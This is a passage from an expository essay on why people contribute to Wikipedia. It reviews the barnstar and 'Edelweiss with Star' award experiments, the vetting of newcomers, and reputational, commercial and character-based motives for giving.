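Restivo and van de Rijt tested whether such awards affect how much people contribute. They took the most productive 1% of the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days, and randomly chose 200 who had never received a barnstar and had no administrative privileges. They gave barnstars to 100 of them and followed all 200 for 90 days.

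Editors who received a barnstar contributed more. The median recipient's total reached 2.94 times the number of edits they had made in the 30 days before the experiment, compared with 2.21 times in the control group. Restivo and van de Rijt describe this as a 60% increase, although 2.94 is only a third higher than 2.21. Subtracting 1 from each figure does give 60%, which would make sense if the totals included the initial 30 days. Recipients were also less likely to stop editing, making up only five of the 19 editors who made no further edits.

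Twelve of the 100 recipients also got another barnstar from somebody else, compared with two people in the control group. The twelve had not been more productive than the other recipients before their next award. Other editors therefore seem to have responded to the first award itself, whereas under indirect reciprocity they would reward the work. This result is based on only 14 people, so it is less certain than the increase in edits. The researchers also counted edits without judging their quality, so the later awards may have been for better work.

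The control group is evidence against a simple explanation based on reputation. These editors were among the most productive on Wikipedia, and everyone could see their contributions, but only 2% received a barnstar in three months. The sample excluded anyone who already had one, so the rate for all active editors may be higher. Still, many people were contributing a great deal without this kind of reward.

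In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) studied newcomers to the German Wikipedia. From September 2012 to July 2013, she and a group of experienced editors ran a new award called "Edelweiss with Star". Each month, 150 randomly chosen newcomers received a notice on their discussion pages and a place on a public list of winners. The other candidates did not know they had missed an award.

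| What the newcomer did in the following month | Received the award | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Made any kind of edit | 42% | 35% |
| Edited an article | 36% | 32% |

Roughly one additional newcomer stayed active for every 14 awards, and recipients remained more likely to be active in each of the following four quarters. Gallus contrasts this lasting effect with earlier research in which people responded to gifts of money only briefly. Because the effect lasted, it is less likely that recipients were just repaying a favour.

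Career gain does not explain the effect either, because most editors used pseudonyms and only the recipients knew that the awards were theirs. Gallus suggests that the award made newcomers feel they belonged to the community, and finds some support for this in their greater willingness to do tedious work behind the scenes. Recipients may also have continued in order to gain status within Wikipedia, since the organisers chose the winners of two higher awards from among earlier recipients. The experiment shows that the award worked but cannot distinguish between these explanations.

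### Vetting newcomers

Before choosing recipients, Gallus had to find newcomers who deserved an award. About 3,000 people made their first edit to an article each month. A computer program removed blocked users and those who had not made at least two edits over five or more days, which left about 500. Gallus then checked these accounts individually to exclude vandals, advertisers and people with more than one account, and required at least one surviving edit to an article. About 370 remained.

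Wikipedia also vets newcomers. Gallus explains that established editors of the German version must approve a newcomer's changes before the public can see them. The rules are complicated, and other editors often delete newcomers' work that breaks them, sometimes with automated tools. These deletions protect the quality of articles but make newcomers much less willing to continue.

Like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, vetting makes it less attractive to misbehave and return under a new name. In that model, newcomers accept dues because they will receive gifts once they are established. But Wikipedia newcomers can read the encyclopaedia whether or not they contribute, so the prospect of status or a sense of belonging has to make up for the unpleasant start. This may explain why a small award had such a large effect.

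### Contributors who cannot expect a return

Anthony, Smith and Williamson found that Wikipedia's most reliable contributions came from anonymous "Good Samaritans" who contributed only once, and so left no lasting identity that others could reward. Registered editors, whom the researchers describe as motivated by reputation and commitment to the community, also made many reliable contributions.

The difference in reliability may partly reflect the kind of work each group does. Someone who corrects a date makes a change nobody has reason to undo, while a regular editor may rewrite a disputed article. Correcting a date also takes little effort, so mild kindness or irritation at the mistake could be enough to motivate it.

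Career gain is a more plausible motive when people contribute under their own names. Veale notes that some contributors use the reputation they gain from free work to get paid work. Their gifts are then partly advertisements, and the return comes from employers or customers who may never have used the free work.

Companies also contribute for commercial reasons. Benkler recalls that IBM announced a billion-dollar investment in open-source software and that Google released Android as open source, which helped it catch up with Apple. A programmer whose employer pays for such work isn't giving a gift, even if the public gets the code for free.

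Personal character also affects who contributes. Hergueux (2014), a thesis on online cooperation with experiments and field evidence, reports signs that cooperative people sort themselves into different roles or groups. If people who return favours in experiments are also more likely to join projects such as Wikipedia, those projects can have high rates of giving even if their norms do little to change anyone's behaviour. Researchers studying what keeps editors active can avoid this problem by giving awards at random, but this method doesn't show why those editors first contributed.
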